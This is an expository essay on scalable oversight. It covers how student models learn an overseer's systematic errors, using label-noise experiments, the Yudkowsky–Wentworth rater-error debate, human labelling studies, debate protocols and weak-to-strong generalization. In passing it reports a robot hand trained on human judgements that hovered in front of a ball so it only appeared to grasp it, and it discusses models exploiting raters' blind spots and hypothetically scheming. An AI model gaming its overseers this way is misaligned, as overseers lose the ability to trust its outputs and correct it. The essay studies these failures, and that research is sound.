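We can calculate how strongly the loss favours learning a systematic error by treating the loss as an encoding length. A model that gives an answer probability $p$ can encode that answer in $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a lower loss means a shorter encoding of the training data. Under Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, the best hypothesis is the one that minimises its own length plus the length of the data encoded with its help.

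Suppose a teacher answers $N$ yes-or-no questions and is right except on a recognisable tenth of them, where it is always wrong. A student that knows the true rule and treats the errors as random can do no better than give the right answer a probability of 90% every time. The average cost per question is

$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.9} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.1} \approx 0.47 \text{ bits},$$

or about $0.47N$ bits in total. A student that has also learned the exception predicts every answer with certainty. It pays only for the length of the exception rule, however many questions there are.

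Suppose the rule takes 200 bits to describe, about the length of 25 characters of plain text. With 100 questions, treating the errors as random takes only 47 bits, so the rule isn't worth learning. The two lengths are equal at about 430 questions. With 10,000 questions, the student would need 4,700 bits to treat the errors as random but only 200 to learn the rule.

If the errors are random, no short rule predicts them. The student could store a list of the questions the teacher got wrong, but the list also takes about $0.47N$ bits and doesn't help with new questions. The student does best to keep the true rule with 90% confidence, and it then answers every question correctly under greedy decoding. More data therefore helps the student overcome random errors but reinforces systematic ones.

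Many real errors lie in between. If the teacher is wrong on 30% of the recognisable tenth of questions, the student still lowers its loss by learning where the teacher is unreliable. It assigns less probability to the right answer on those questions, but that answer remains the most probable. If the teacher is wrong on 70% of them, the mistake becomes the most probable answer. So a student that decodes greedily repeats an error if it can recognise the questions where the error occurs and the teacher gives that wrong answer to them more often than the right one.

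The calculation describes an ideal learner that weighs every possible rule. Real networks don't learn that way, so experiments have to show how closely the networks follow the ideal.

### Early tests on image classifiers

Rolnick and colleagues, whose networks could learn with a hundred random labels for every clean one, also tested noise that favoured one wrong label. For every correctly labelled digit in MNIST, they added twenty copies with noisy labels. When they spread these labels evenly over the ten digits, the correct label made up about 14% of the total and each wrong label about 9.5%. They then made one wrong label increasingly common until it was as frequent as the correct one. In some runs this was the digit that networks most easily confuse with the true one, in others the digit they confuse least, and in others a random choice.

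Accuracy stayed near its level under evenly spread noise until the favoured wrong label was about as common as the correct one, and then it dropped. Which wrong digit was favoured made little difference. The result fits the theory, but the experiment stopped when the two labels were equally common, so it didn't test a wrong label that was more common than the correct one. The noise also didn't depend on the image, so the labels contained no exception for particular images that the network could learn.

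Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, studied labeling mistakes already present in ten popular datasets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged label, or each one in a sample for the largest datasets. The estimated share of wrong test labels was at least 3.3% on average, and about 6% in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Most of the errors were systematic confusions between particular categories.

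Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 trained networks on only the ImageNet photographs for which the workers had agreed on a label different from the original.

| Network | Rank by original, wrong labels | Rank by corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 1st | 29th |
| Xception | 2nd | 24th |
| ResNet-50 | 20th | 2nd |
| ResNet-18 | 34th | 1st |

NASNet-large, a much bigger network than ResNet-18, reproduced the original mistakes more often. Thirteen networks tested on CIFAR-10 showed the same trend. The networks had not trained on these test images, so they can't have memorised the wrong labels. They had apparently learned a pattern of mistakes and extended it to new photographs, as the description-length calculation would predict for a student with room for more exceptions.

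The evidence that size was the cause is weaker than the table suggests. A network's answer can match the wrong label or the corrected one but not both, so the comparison itself produces some reversal in the rankings. Northcutt and colleagues also used a ResNet-50 both to find the suspicious photographs and to propose the corrected labels, which may have favoured similar networks. They say they didn't isolate the cause. Larger networks might have fitted errors in the training labels more closely or reacted more strongly to the change in labels, or their designers might have tuned them on a validation set with the same errors. The effect on the whole benchmark was small, because the photographs in this comparison made up only 2.9% of the cleaned-up test set. ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on corrected labels if that share reached 9%.

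### A test on contradictory solutions

Both of those tests used old image classifiers. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in some training sets and followed one false rule for each type of problem in others.

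For each problem, Krestnikov divided the probability the model gave the correct solution by the total probability it gave that solution and every wrong solution the error generator could have written. A model that copies the frequencies in its training text scores 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59% when the errors were random but 49% when they followed a single false rule, so it gave the correct solution no advantage in the second case. Smaller models gave it no advantage even when the errors were random, although the measure is biased downwards at those sizes.

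The difference in actual answers was larger. Under greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, the 86-million-parameter model solved 53% of test problems after training with random errors and 36% after training with the false rule. Random errors are spread over many wrong answers, so the correct answer can become the most probable one even when its own probability hasn't risen.

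Krestnikov also tested mixtures in which false solutions outnumbered correct ones, whereas Rolnick and colleagues had stopped at a tie. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. At 80%, it did so in 90%.

Another experiment varied how easily the model could predict the false answer. The wrong solutions added some amount to a product, and the training sets differed in what determined that amount. The table gives results on new problems for a model with 474 million parameters.

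| What determined the wrong amount | Correct answer's share against all possible wrong answers | Correct answer's share against the wrong answer in use |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 55% | – |
| Last digit of one number | 43% | 65% |
| Sum of two last digits | 49% | 89% |
| Sum of three last digits | 49% | 92% |

With a one-digit rule, the model gave the wrong answer produced by the rule roughly half as much probability as the correct one. With a two-digit rule, the wrong answer got about an eighth as much. The model had partly learned the easy rule but barely learned the harder ones. Models with up to three billion parameters showed the same contrast between chance and the one-digit rule. Krestnikov cautions that a share below 50% could also come from lower confidence in the arithmetic, and that the training sets did not contain identical problems.

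These results support only part of the description-length argument. Krestnikov had expected models to reject a false rule more firmly the more constants it required them to store. An early version of the paper claimed this effect, but the current version withdraws the claim. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 52% against a rule with four constants and 51% against one with 64. The share depended instead on whether the model could predict the false answer. One unexplained exception was the simplest of these rules, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution. Against it, the correct answer's share was 56%.

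These models learned everything from contradictory text. A pretrained student that already does arithmetic well starts out strongly biased toward the right answer, and Krestnikov makes no claims about such models.

### The dispute over raters' errors

Rolnick and colleagues' result became part of an argument about whether human oversight can make very capable AI systems safe. In *AGI Ruin*, his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky had called raters' errors "regular, compactly describable, predictable", and argued that perfectly learning and maximising their ratings would kill the raters.

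The description-length calculation supports his premise that the best predictor of a rater's answers includes the rater's regular errors, although Krestnikov's models only partly learned even an easy false rule. The lethal conclusion also depends on the system maximising ratings. A student that imitates answers encounters a rater's blind spots as often as they come up in ordinary questions, but a system that searches for the most highly rated output will encounter them far more often, because outputs that look better than they are get high ratings.

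In Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), the optimist, Simplicia, uses the noise experiments to question Yudkowsky's argument. She grants that the argument sounds plausible as philosophy, but recalls that networks can learn MNIST from twenty noisy labels per correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any wrong one. She asks why biased ratings wouldn't also cause just a small loss of performance. The scene ends as the pessimist, Doomimir, is about to present his own evidence.

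In the comments, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, pointed out that the experimenters had never let a wrong label become more common than the correct one. By his reading of their chart, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50% when a wrong label became as common as the correct one. He explained this by supposing that a network learns how often each label occurs. If 20% of the 1s are labelled 7, the network gives 7 a probability of about 20% when shown a 1, and its top answer is still 1. Once most of the 1s are labelled 7, its top answer becomes 7. The same mechanism would teach a network the wrong answer to questions that raters usually get wrong, which are the questions Yudkowsky worries about. Wentworth thought the experiment fitted Yudkowsky's story, though he added that it wasn't very relevant either way.

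Wentworth's explanation follows from the form of the loss. He also predicted what happens when false solutions outnumber correct ones, and Krestnikov's later results with 60% and 80% false solutions matched that prediction.

Another commenter, who had cited the noise experiments against Yudkowsky, objected that mislabelling ones as sevens often, but less than half the time, is also an error with a compact description. If regular errors were so harmful, the commenter argued, accuracy should have fallen steadily as this one became more common, and it hadn't. But the flat curve is poor evidence for either side. Wentworth's account predicts it too, since a network's top answer doesn't show what the network has learned about the less common labels.

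The same commenter noted that accuracy in some of the experiments declined as random labels were added, even though the correct label remained the most common. On Wentworth's account, accuracy should have stayed level. Someone else suggested that it fell because the networks had too little data. Measurements by Rolnick and colleagues support this, since their networks reached similar accuracy at different noise levels when given enough clean labels.

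A third objection was that a network's outputs mean only what people take them to mean. If most images of the digit 1 are labeled 7, a network that answers 7 for them has learned how that dataset uses the label. This description fits a teacher who swaps two names throughout, but it doesn't fit an overseer who uses "edible" correctly for most mushrooms and wrongly for those with ringed stems.

An example with cards shows how random and systematic errors affect a student differently. Deck A contains only zeros and deck B only ones. Someone swaps a third of the cards between them, so that deck A is now two thirds zeros. If the swapped cards were chosen at random, the best guess for any card in deck A is zero, and a student that learns this will be right about every card in the original deck. If instead every third card in deck A is a one, the share of wrong cards is the same, but a student can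 learn the pattern and will then be wrong about a third of the original deck.

Wentworth's criterion should be applied to the most common answer within each group of questions that the student can recognise. If 20% of the 1s in a dataset are labelled 7, and these are all the slanted 1s, then the most common label for a slanted 1 is wrong. Similarly, an overseer who is right 95% of the time can be wrong about nearly every question of some rare kind. The label noise in Rolnick and colleagues' experiment didn't depend on the image, so the experiment couldn't test this and gives little support to either Simplicia's optimism or Yudkowsky's pessimism.

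The rest of the exchange was about pretraining. Davis conceded that searching all possible programs for the one with the highest reward would find one that only pursues seizing the reward, but argued that pretraining followed by limited fine-tuning might produce something different. Wentworth, writing in Doomimir's voice, replied that raters' mistakes are easy to predict, especially for a model that has read the internet. He mentioned a simulated robot hand, trained on human judgements, that learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. Davis answered that this system had learned from scratch by trial and error, whereas language models get most of their abilities from pretraining.

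Pretraining seems both to give the student a better grasp of the truth before fine-tuning begins and to shorten the description of the overseer's mistakes. If a student needs only 50 bits to express an exception, instead of 200, including the exception shortens the total description after about 110 questions instead of 430. With unlimited data, reproducing the mistake gives a lower loss in either case. With a few thousand demonstrations, one commenter observed, the outcome depends on how fast the student learns the task and how fast it learns the errors. Stopping early could keep performance from falling, though in that commenter's view it would also keep performance from rising.

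Wentworth also warned that experimenters can easily miss this kind of failure, because they often score a model with the same sort of human judgement that trained it. In Northcutt and colleagues' comparison, for example, NASNet-large ranked first on the mislabelled photographs when scored against the original labels, but among the worst when scored against the corrected ones. Both sides of the dispute cited experiments in which strong models learn from weak ones, which avoid this problem by holding back the true answers for scoring.

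## The mistakes human overseers make

An overseer's random errors can cancel out, but a student model tends to learn the systematic ones, so it matters which kind people make. Education researchers have long held that many of schoolchildren's errors are systematic. *MalruleLib* (2026), a collection of mathematical misconceptions in executable form, traces the idea to Brown and Burton, who argued in 1978 that many wrong answers come from coherent procedures. A child who thinks 0.29 is larger than 0.3 because 29 is larger than 3 will get a whole class of comparisons wrong in the same way, and such misconceptions are very stable. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, expect that adults who write demonstrations in a hurry also tend to make systematic errors, which they attribute to social biases and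 failures of reasoning.

Measurements of adult labellers show a mixture. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the label that person $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}.$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true label, $\beta_j$ is error due to the item's difficulty, $\rho_i$ is the person's stable tendency, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is situational noise, such as the effect of fatigue. Asking the same person again averages out the situational noise, and asking other people averages out individual tendencies. Neither removes the error when an item misleads everyone in the same direction.

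Chew and colleagues looked for these components in 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had judged whether the second sentence of each pair followed from the first, and had reviewed the judgements two months later. All three sources of error were present, and differences between items were the largest. The odds of a wrong label were about nine times higher for ambiguous items than for others. But the researchers measured ambiguity from the labelling patterns themselves, and they defined a wrong label as one that differed from the consensus, so a mistake that all four people made would have counted as correct. When they counted as wrong only the labels that people later rejected themselves, almost all the structured variation was between people. Chew and colleagues concluded that much of the disagreement reflected different but consistent readings of the sentences.

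### Forty people and a robot arm

Overseers supply demonstrations as well as labels. In *Demonstration Sidetracks*, Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied full demonstrations by 40 passers-by at a robot in a university atrium. Each person practised for up to three minutes with an Xbox controller, then had one attempt to make the robot's arm pick up a jar of topping and pour it over ice cream. Two robotics experts replayed the attempts in simulation and marked the wasted or harmful movements, and a third checked their work.

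The demonstrations showed four recurring patterns. People explored the controls with movements that didn't advance the task, moved the arm the wrong way by mistake, went back and forth to line it up with its target, and paused for a second or more. An average demonstration contained 14 such episodes, which took up 48% of the recorded time. Even so, 33 of the 40 people completed the task. Unlike Chelsea's trace, which had good steps but a wrong conclusion, most of these demonstrations succeeded despite poor steps, so a check of the outcome alone would have accepted them.

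Fang and colleagues argue that these mistakes are not random, because they cluster around changes of sub-task, such as from grasping the jar to lifting it. They found that 59% of the mistakes fell within four seconds of a change, but mistakes scattered evenly over the demonstration could produce nearly the same figure. A demonstration lasted about 84 seconds and had six changes, so windows of four seconds on either side of each change would cover up to 48 seconds, or 57% of the time. The evidence about location is better, since 73% of the lining-up movements began and ended within 10 centimetres of a jar or the cup. But the definition explains some of this, because a movement only counted as lining up if it brought the arm closer to its target.

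The clearest pattern came from the controller, on which each button or joystick moved the arm in one dimension. People used only one control at a time during 75% of the arm's movement time. A robot that imitated them would probably learn to move along one axis at a time, and demonstrations from another thousand people using the same controller would reinforce the habit.

### Checking answers from an AI

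Overseers increasingly approve or reject work produced by AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested how well people do this outside their field. They recruited 106 British freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave an initial probability for each option and then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final probability. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

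GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so on average both groups would have done slightly better by accepting every answer. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, so the research had some value. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Medical, legal and language experts later judged that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

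Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Some of the increase may have been reasonable, because finding nothing against a usually reliable source is weak evidence that it is right. But the errors still follow a regular pattern. These overseers would approve wrong answers that a non-expert can't refute in 20 minutes, and a student trained on the approved answers would learn GPT-4's mistakes.

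Recchia and colleagues also question an earlier, more encouraging result. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia's team reanalysed the transcripts for MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. Conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 human turns, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when the person didn't consult the model at all. They suggest that people often answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

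Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and a model gets 70% of any set of questions right. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest, the pair scores 30% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%, even though the person has never found a flaw in the model's reasoning. The advantage disappears once the model can answer every question the person can. The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, since harder questions could also lead to longer conversations. The pattern didn't appear on a second test about long stories, where people had too little time to read the story and so seldom knew the answer.

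Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple procedures they tested. In an earlier experiment of theirs, the model alone scored 75%, people who chatted with it scored 69%, and people who also read its arguments for both options scored 73%. More elaborate procedures may do better. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people improved their judgements about ten scientific and technological discoveries after a debate between opposing sides. Results for AI judges were less consistent. In one condition, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

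### What more overseers can add

A developer might hope to fix such errors by hiring more people. Suppose that $n$ overseers estimate the same quantity, that each one's error has variance $s^2$, and that the errors of any two have correlation $r$. The variance of their average combines $n$ individual variances with $n(n-1)$ covariances:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n s^2 + n(n-1)\, r s^2\right] = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

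If the overseers' errors are independent, their correlation $r$ is zero and the variance of the average estimate shrinks towards zero as the group grows. With $r = 0.3$, averaging five overseers' estimates leaves 44% of the original variance, and averaging twenty leaves 33.5%. At least 30% remains however many overseers the developer hires, because that part of the error is common to all of them. A bias that shifts every estimate by the same amount on every question doesn't appear in the variance, and averaging doesn't reduce it.

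The same formula, $n/(1+(n-1)r)$, gives the number of independent overseers that a group is equivalent to. With $r = 0.3$, this number can never exceed 3.3, however large the group. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI judges from seven model families, which decided how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. If the judges had been equally accurate but independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

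People did better in Kohli's estimate, with ten human labels per item worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. By the formula, that implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. But the "true" label in this comparison was the majority choice of 100 people, so if most people misread a sentence, the misreading counted as correct. The figures therefore leave out the shared errors that matter most here. The correlation is also likely to be higher among overseers who have all read the same AI's answer first, as Recchia and colleagues' participants had.

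### Assuming that errors are rare

Developers who can't remove systematic errors might design oversight that tolerates a limited number of them. Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute proposed this in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that for questions $x$ drawn from a distribution $\mu$, the human answer is wrong with at most a small probability $\varepsilon$, but nobody knows which answers are wrong.

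Irving built a rule for AI debate on this assumption. In a debate, one AI system, Alice, defends a statement and another, Bob, attacks it. Their argument leads to smaller questions that a person can answer. Under the new rule, Bob also chooses a set of questions that makes up no more than $\varepsilon$ of the distribution, and he can replace the person's answer to any question in that set with any answer he likes.

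If the overseer labels every mushroom with a ringed stem edible, Alice can win an ordinary debate for the false claim that a basket of poisonous ringed mushrooms is safe by asking the overseer. Under Irving's rule, Bob can overrule the overseer on questions about ringed stems, provided those questions are rare enough. He could do the same if the mushrooms were edible, so Alice would then need another kind of evidence, perhaps from a chemical test. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that holds despite errors on any fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions. Irving was less sure what happens when their computing power is limited.

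The rule also depends on which questions the fraction covers. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer the discussion to strange questions that lie mostly within that 1%. People would then be wrong nearly every time, even though the assumption still held. Developers could instead measure the fraction over the questions debaters ask, which they can observe, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of those questions correctly.

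Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could choose $\varepsilon$ by experiment when many of the important questions have no known answers to check the human answers against. He also doubted that many true statements would survive the rule. Suppose the person is replaced by an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop, and Alice wants to show that one particular program stops. Bob can overrule the oracle on every question relevant to that program, because these are a tiny fraction of questions about all programs. Alice then loses unless she can prove the claim without the oracle.

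Irving offered two ways to set $\varepsilon$. Developers could sometimes get better answers by giving teams of experts more time, and use those answers to estimate how often ordinary overseers are wrong. This would reveal only the errors that more effort would correct. Developers could also raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this second method "isn't amazing". It measures how much error the system can tolerate, which may be less than people make. His reply didn't address the oracle example.

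Later theoretical results also depend on what people's judgements are like. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a debate procedure with worst-case guarantees for sufficiently stable problems, roughly those whose answers don't change when human judgements shift a little. It proves that no procedure can improve on this one, in a precise sense, without further assumptions about the structure of those judgements.

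### Work that nobody can check reliably

The assumption that people are rarely wrong may be false for some tasks. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this is likely in AI safety research, their main example of work that is hard to supervise. AI systems learn the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss, and they may also make mistakes unlike those of human researchers, which reviewers don't know to look for. They may also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

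Overseers can make mistakes even if every piece of research is sound on its own terms. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Suppose a reviewer starts at a 50% probability of scheming and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But the papers might all rely on one theory of how AI systems behave, such as the persona selection model. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, which would make the papers worthless, the probability of scheming is about 5%. A second reviewer who accepts the same theory would make the same mistake.

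This is an argument about future research, and Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often reviewers miss such errors. Recent corrections to difficult test sets give some idea of how many errors experts can leave in work that is hard to check. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists review questions and reference answers written by other experts. In a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, they repaired 29 and discarded one. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a similar correction to FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Reviewers found errors in 42% of its 350 problems, revising 135 and removing 12.

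Many of the physics defects were missing assumptions or ambiguous wording, so these figures don't mean that experts give wrong answers half the time. The questions also had definite answers that other experts could work out again, a kind of check that Irving had in mind and that safety research often lacks. For another set, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only the questions on which the grader had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol wrong, and discarded 86 of the 202 as flawed. They would have missed any question on which the expert and the model made the same mistake, because the grader would have marked the model's answer correct.

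## Strong students taught by weak supervisors

On tasks that people can't check, nobody can measure how many of an overseer's mistakes a student picks up. In 2023, Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, instead chose tasks with known answers and used a small language model as the overseer. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. To estimate the larger model's ceiling, they also fine-tuned it on correct labels. If the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor, this is called *weak-to-strong generalization*.

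Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

In a side experiment, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs to train a newer vision model. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The student reached 64.2% accuracy with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones. It therefore closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own with correct labels, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 42%.

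The main experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% when the two models were close in size. The students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, and usually recovered about 10% of the gap. Developers use such predictions to train assistants, so Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably work poorly for models much more capable than people.

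With unlimited data the PGR should be zero, but these students trained on limited data, usually for a short time. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had finished one pass through the training set. The student was learning a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes and applying it to new questions. It can't have been memorising individual wrong labels over repeated passes, as the networks trained on random errors did, because it had seen each example at most once.

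On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points. Finding that moment requires correct labels, which a developer with only weak labels doesn't have. Stopping when the student best matched the weak labels raised the PGR by only about 5 points.

### How many of the student's mistakes are copies

Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer. Their agreement rate was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if the student repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes.

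John Wentworth, in the forum exchange about raters' errors, used the paper's charts to estimate how much this mattered. He put the supervisor's accuracy on the language tasks at about 60%. The student agreed with it in about 90% of the cases where it was right, and in very roughly 70% of the cases where it was wrong. The second figure varied a lot with the size of the models, so he picked a middle value. For 100 questions, his figures give:

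| | Supervisor right | Supervisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student agrees | 54 (student right) | 28 (student wrong) |
| Student disagrees | 6 (student wrong) | 12 (student right) |

Of the student's 34 wrong answers, 28 match the supervisor's. Wentworth concluded that learning the supervisor's errors was already the main thing holding the student back. The table fits the paper's written description, since the two models agree on 82 questions, many more than the 60 the supervisor answers correctly.

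Another commenter objected that the student would have missed some of those 28 questions anyway. With only two possible answers, any mistake on a question the supervisor got wrong counts as agreement. A student that guessed at random would match, on average, 20 of the supervisor's 40 mistakes without copying anything. Different models also get some of the same questions wrong. A student and supervisor of about the same size made very similar mistakes, but two such models would do so even if both had trained on correct labels.

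To separate copied mistakes from ordinary ones, we need to know how the student does with correct labels. Burns and colleagues give a median PGR of about 25% for the largest student with the smallest supervisor. In Wentworth's table, the student scores 6 points higher than its supervisor. If that is a quarter of the gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels, the latter would score 84% and miss 16 questions. At one extreme, all 16 are among the 40 that the supervisor missed, and the weak labels account for 12 of the 28 shared mistakes. If the 16 are spread evenly over all the questions, about 6 fall among those 40, and the weak labels account for about 22.

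So copying probably explains between 12 and 22 of the 34 errors, not Wentworth's 28. This is still at least two thirds of the 18 points that separate the student from its ceiling, so his conclusion is better supported than his figure. The estimate is crude because it combines a middle value from one chart with a median for the largest student.

Burns and colleagues also tried to reduce the copying directly, by training the student partly on its own opinion. For a yes-or-no question, the target became

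$$(1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat f(x),$$

where $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's probability of "yes" and $\hat f(x)$ is the student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. For the largest students, the weight $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 but the student leans towards "yes", the final target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75, or about 0.83.

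With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. If the ceiling is 84%, accuracy would rise from 66% to about 79% with the same labels, so about 13 of the 34 errors per 100 questions would be avoidable. The student's agreement with the supervisor fell mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. The method helped little, or did harm, when the two models were close in size. It also relied on knowing roughly what share of the answers should be "yes".

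Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Northcutt and colleagues' image classifiers had shown the opposite trend. One participant in the forum exchange took the language model result as evidence that learned errors don't obviously lead to disaster. But a larger student also makes fewer mistakes of its own, which lowers its agreement with the supervisor on questions the supervisor got wrong. The trend may also depend on the kind of mistake small language models make.

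### The same error rate with different errors

Burns and colleagues tested this in an appendix. For each language task they made several sets of labels, all with the same error rate as a particular weak model. One set consisted of the weak model's own labels. To make the others, they started from correct labels and flipped some of them:

- random questions;
- the longest questions;
- the shortest questions;
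- the questions on which the strong model, trained on correct labels, was least confident;
- the questions on which that model was most confidently correct.

The share of the gap that students recovered varied widely between these sets, so a developer who knew only that the labels were, say, 70% accurate could not have predicted how good the student would be.

The sets also differed in what happened during training. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout. When the answers to the longest questions were flipped, students began to reproduce the errors much sooner. Length is easy to detect, and training favours short exceptions such as "give the opposite answer when the question is long". The weak model's real errors gave an intermediate result, with students often improving first and then fitting the errors.

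The last two sets vary how the errors relate to what the student could know. If the wrong labels fall where a well-trained strong model is unsure, the student loses less by learning them. If they fall where that model is confidently right, each error the student learns makes it miss a question it could have answered. An overseer's error rate can be the same in both cases.

A simpler experiment let the researchers fully control what the student could copy. They recorded a mid-sized model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as it read a set of science questions. The supervisor was a linear classifier that used only some of these numbers. The student was a linear classifier that used all of them, so it could copy the supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest. The student was barely more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the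 same number of random label flips, the student became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

They then combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers. The student recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips, because the random errors cancelled out but the supervisor's own mistakes did not.

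In a last test, they made copying trivial by ending every prompt with the weak model's answer, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct", and then asking the student for its own answer. The average PGR fell to 0.2%, from around 20% on the original tasks. Training the student partly on its own answers raised the average only to about 5%, compared with around 80% on the original tasks.

These results make the main experiment less reassuring. A small model's mistakes may be hard for a large model to reproduce, but Burns and colleagues expect future models to represent human behavior well, which would make human mistakes easy to predict. They also note that their students had been pretrained on human-written text, including good answers to similar questions. If a model knew more than any person, its best answers would not have been in that text. The AlexNet experiment avoids this second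 problem because its students were pretrained on unlabeled images.

EleutherAI, a research group that ran its own weak-to-strong experiments, gives a Bayesian description. The training data are better evidence for the weak model's rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student gives the truth a higher prior probability. As in the description-length calculation, more data of the same kind would shift the student towards the rules of thumb.

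### What the student leaves behind

In one setting, we can prove how much a student improves on its teacher. Suppose a teacher scores essays, giving long ones 3 points too many and short ones 3 too few. It also adds 4 points for neat handwriting and subtracts 4 for untidy handwriting. Half the essays are long, half are neat, and handwriting is unrelated to the text. The teacher is therefore off by 7 points on half the essays and by 1 point on the other half, so its mean squared error is (49 + 1)/2 = 25.

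The student is given only typed copies. It can learn the teacher's preference for long essays, but the handwriting bonus acts as random error in its training data and averages out. The student's scores are off by 3 points, for a squared error of 9. The teacher's mean squared error is 25. The mean squared difference between student and teacher is 16, which comes only from the handwriting bonus, and the student's error is lower than the teacher's by exactly this amount (25 − 16 = 9).

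Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version of this. Let $f^*$ be the true function, $f_w$ the teacher's, and $V$ the set of functions the student can represent. They assume that $V$ contains the truth and is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in $V$ is also in $V$. If the student $f_s$ is the member of $V$ closest to the teacher, then

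$$\|f_s - f^*\|^2 \;\le\; \|f_w - f^*\|^2 - \|f_s - f_w\|^2,$$

where the double bars with a square stand for the mean squared difference over all inputs. The last term is called the misfit. For the essays, the three functions form a right-angled triangle:

```
  teacher
     |\
     | \
   4 |  \  5
     |   \
     |    \
  student--truth
        3

  (the bottom side lies in V)
```

The proof starts with a small step from the student towards the truth, which stays inside $V$ because $V$ is convex. The student is already the closest point of $V$ to the teacher, so the step can't lead any closer to the teacher. The angle at the student's corner must then be at least 90 degrees, and the Pythagorean theorem gives the inequality. When $V$ is a flat space, such as the linear functions of a fixed set of features, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the inequality becomes an equality.

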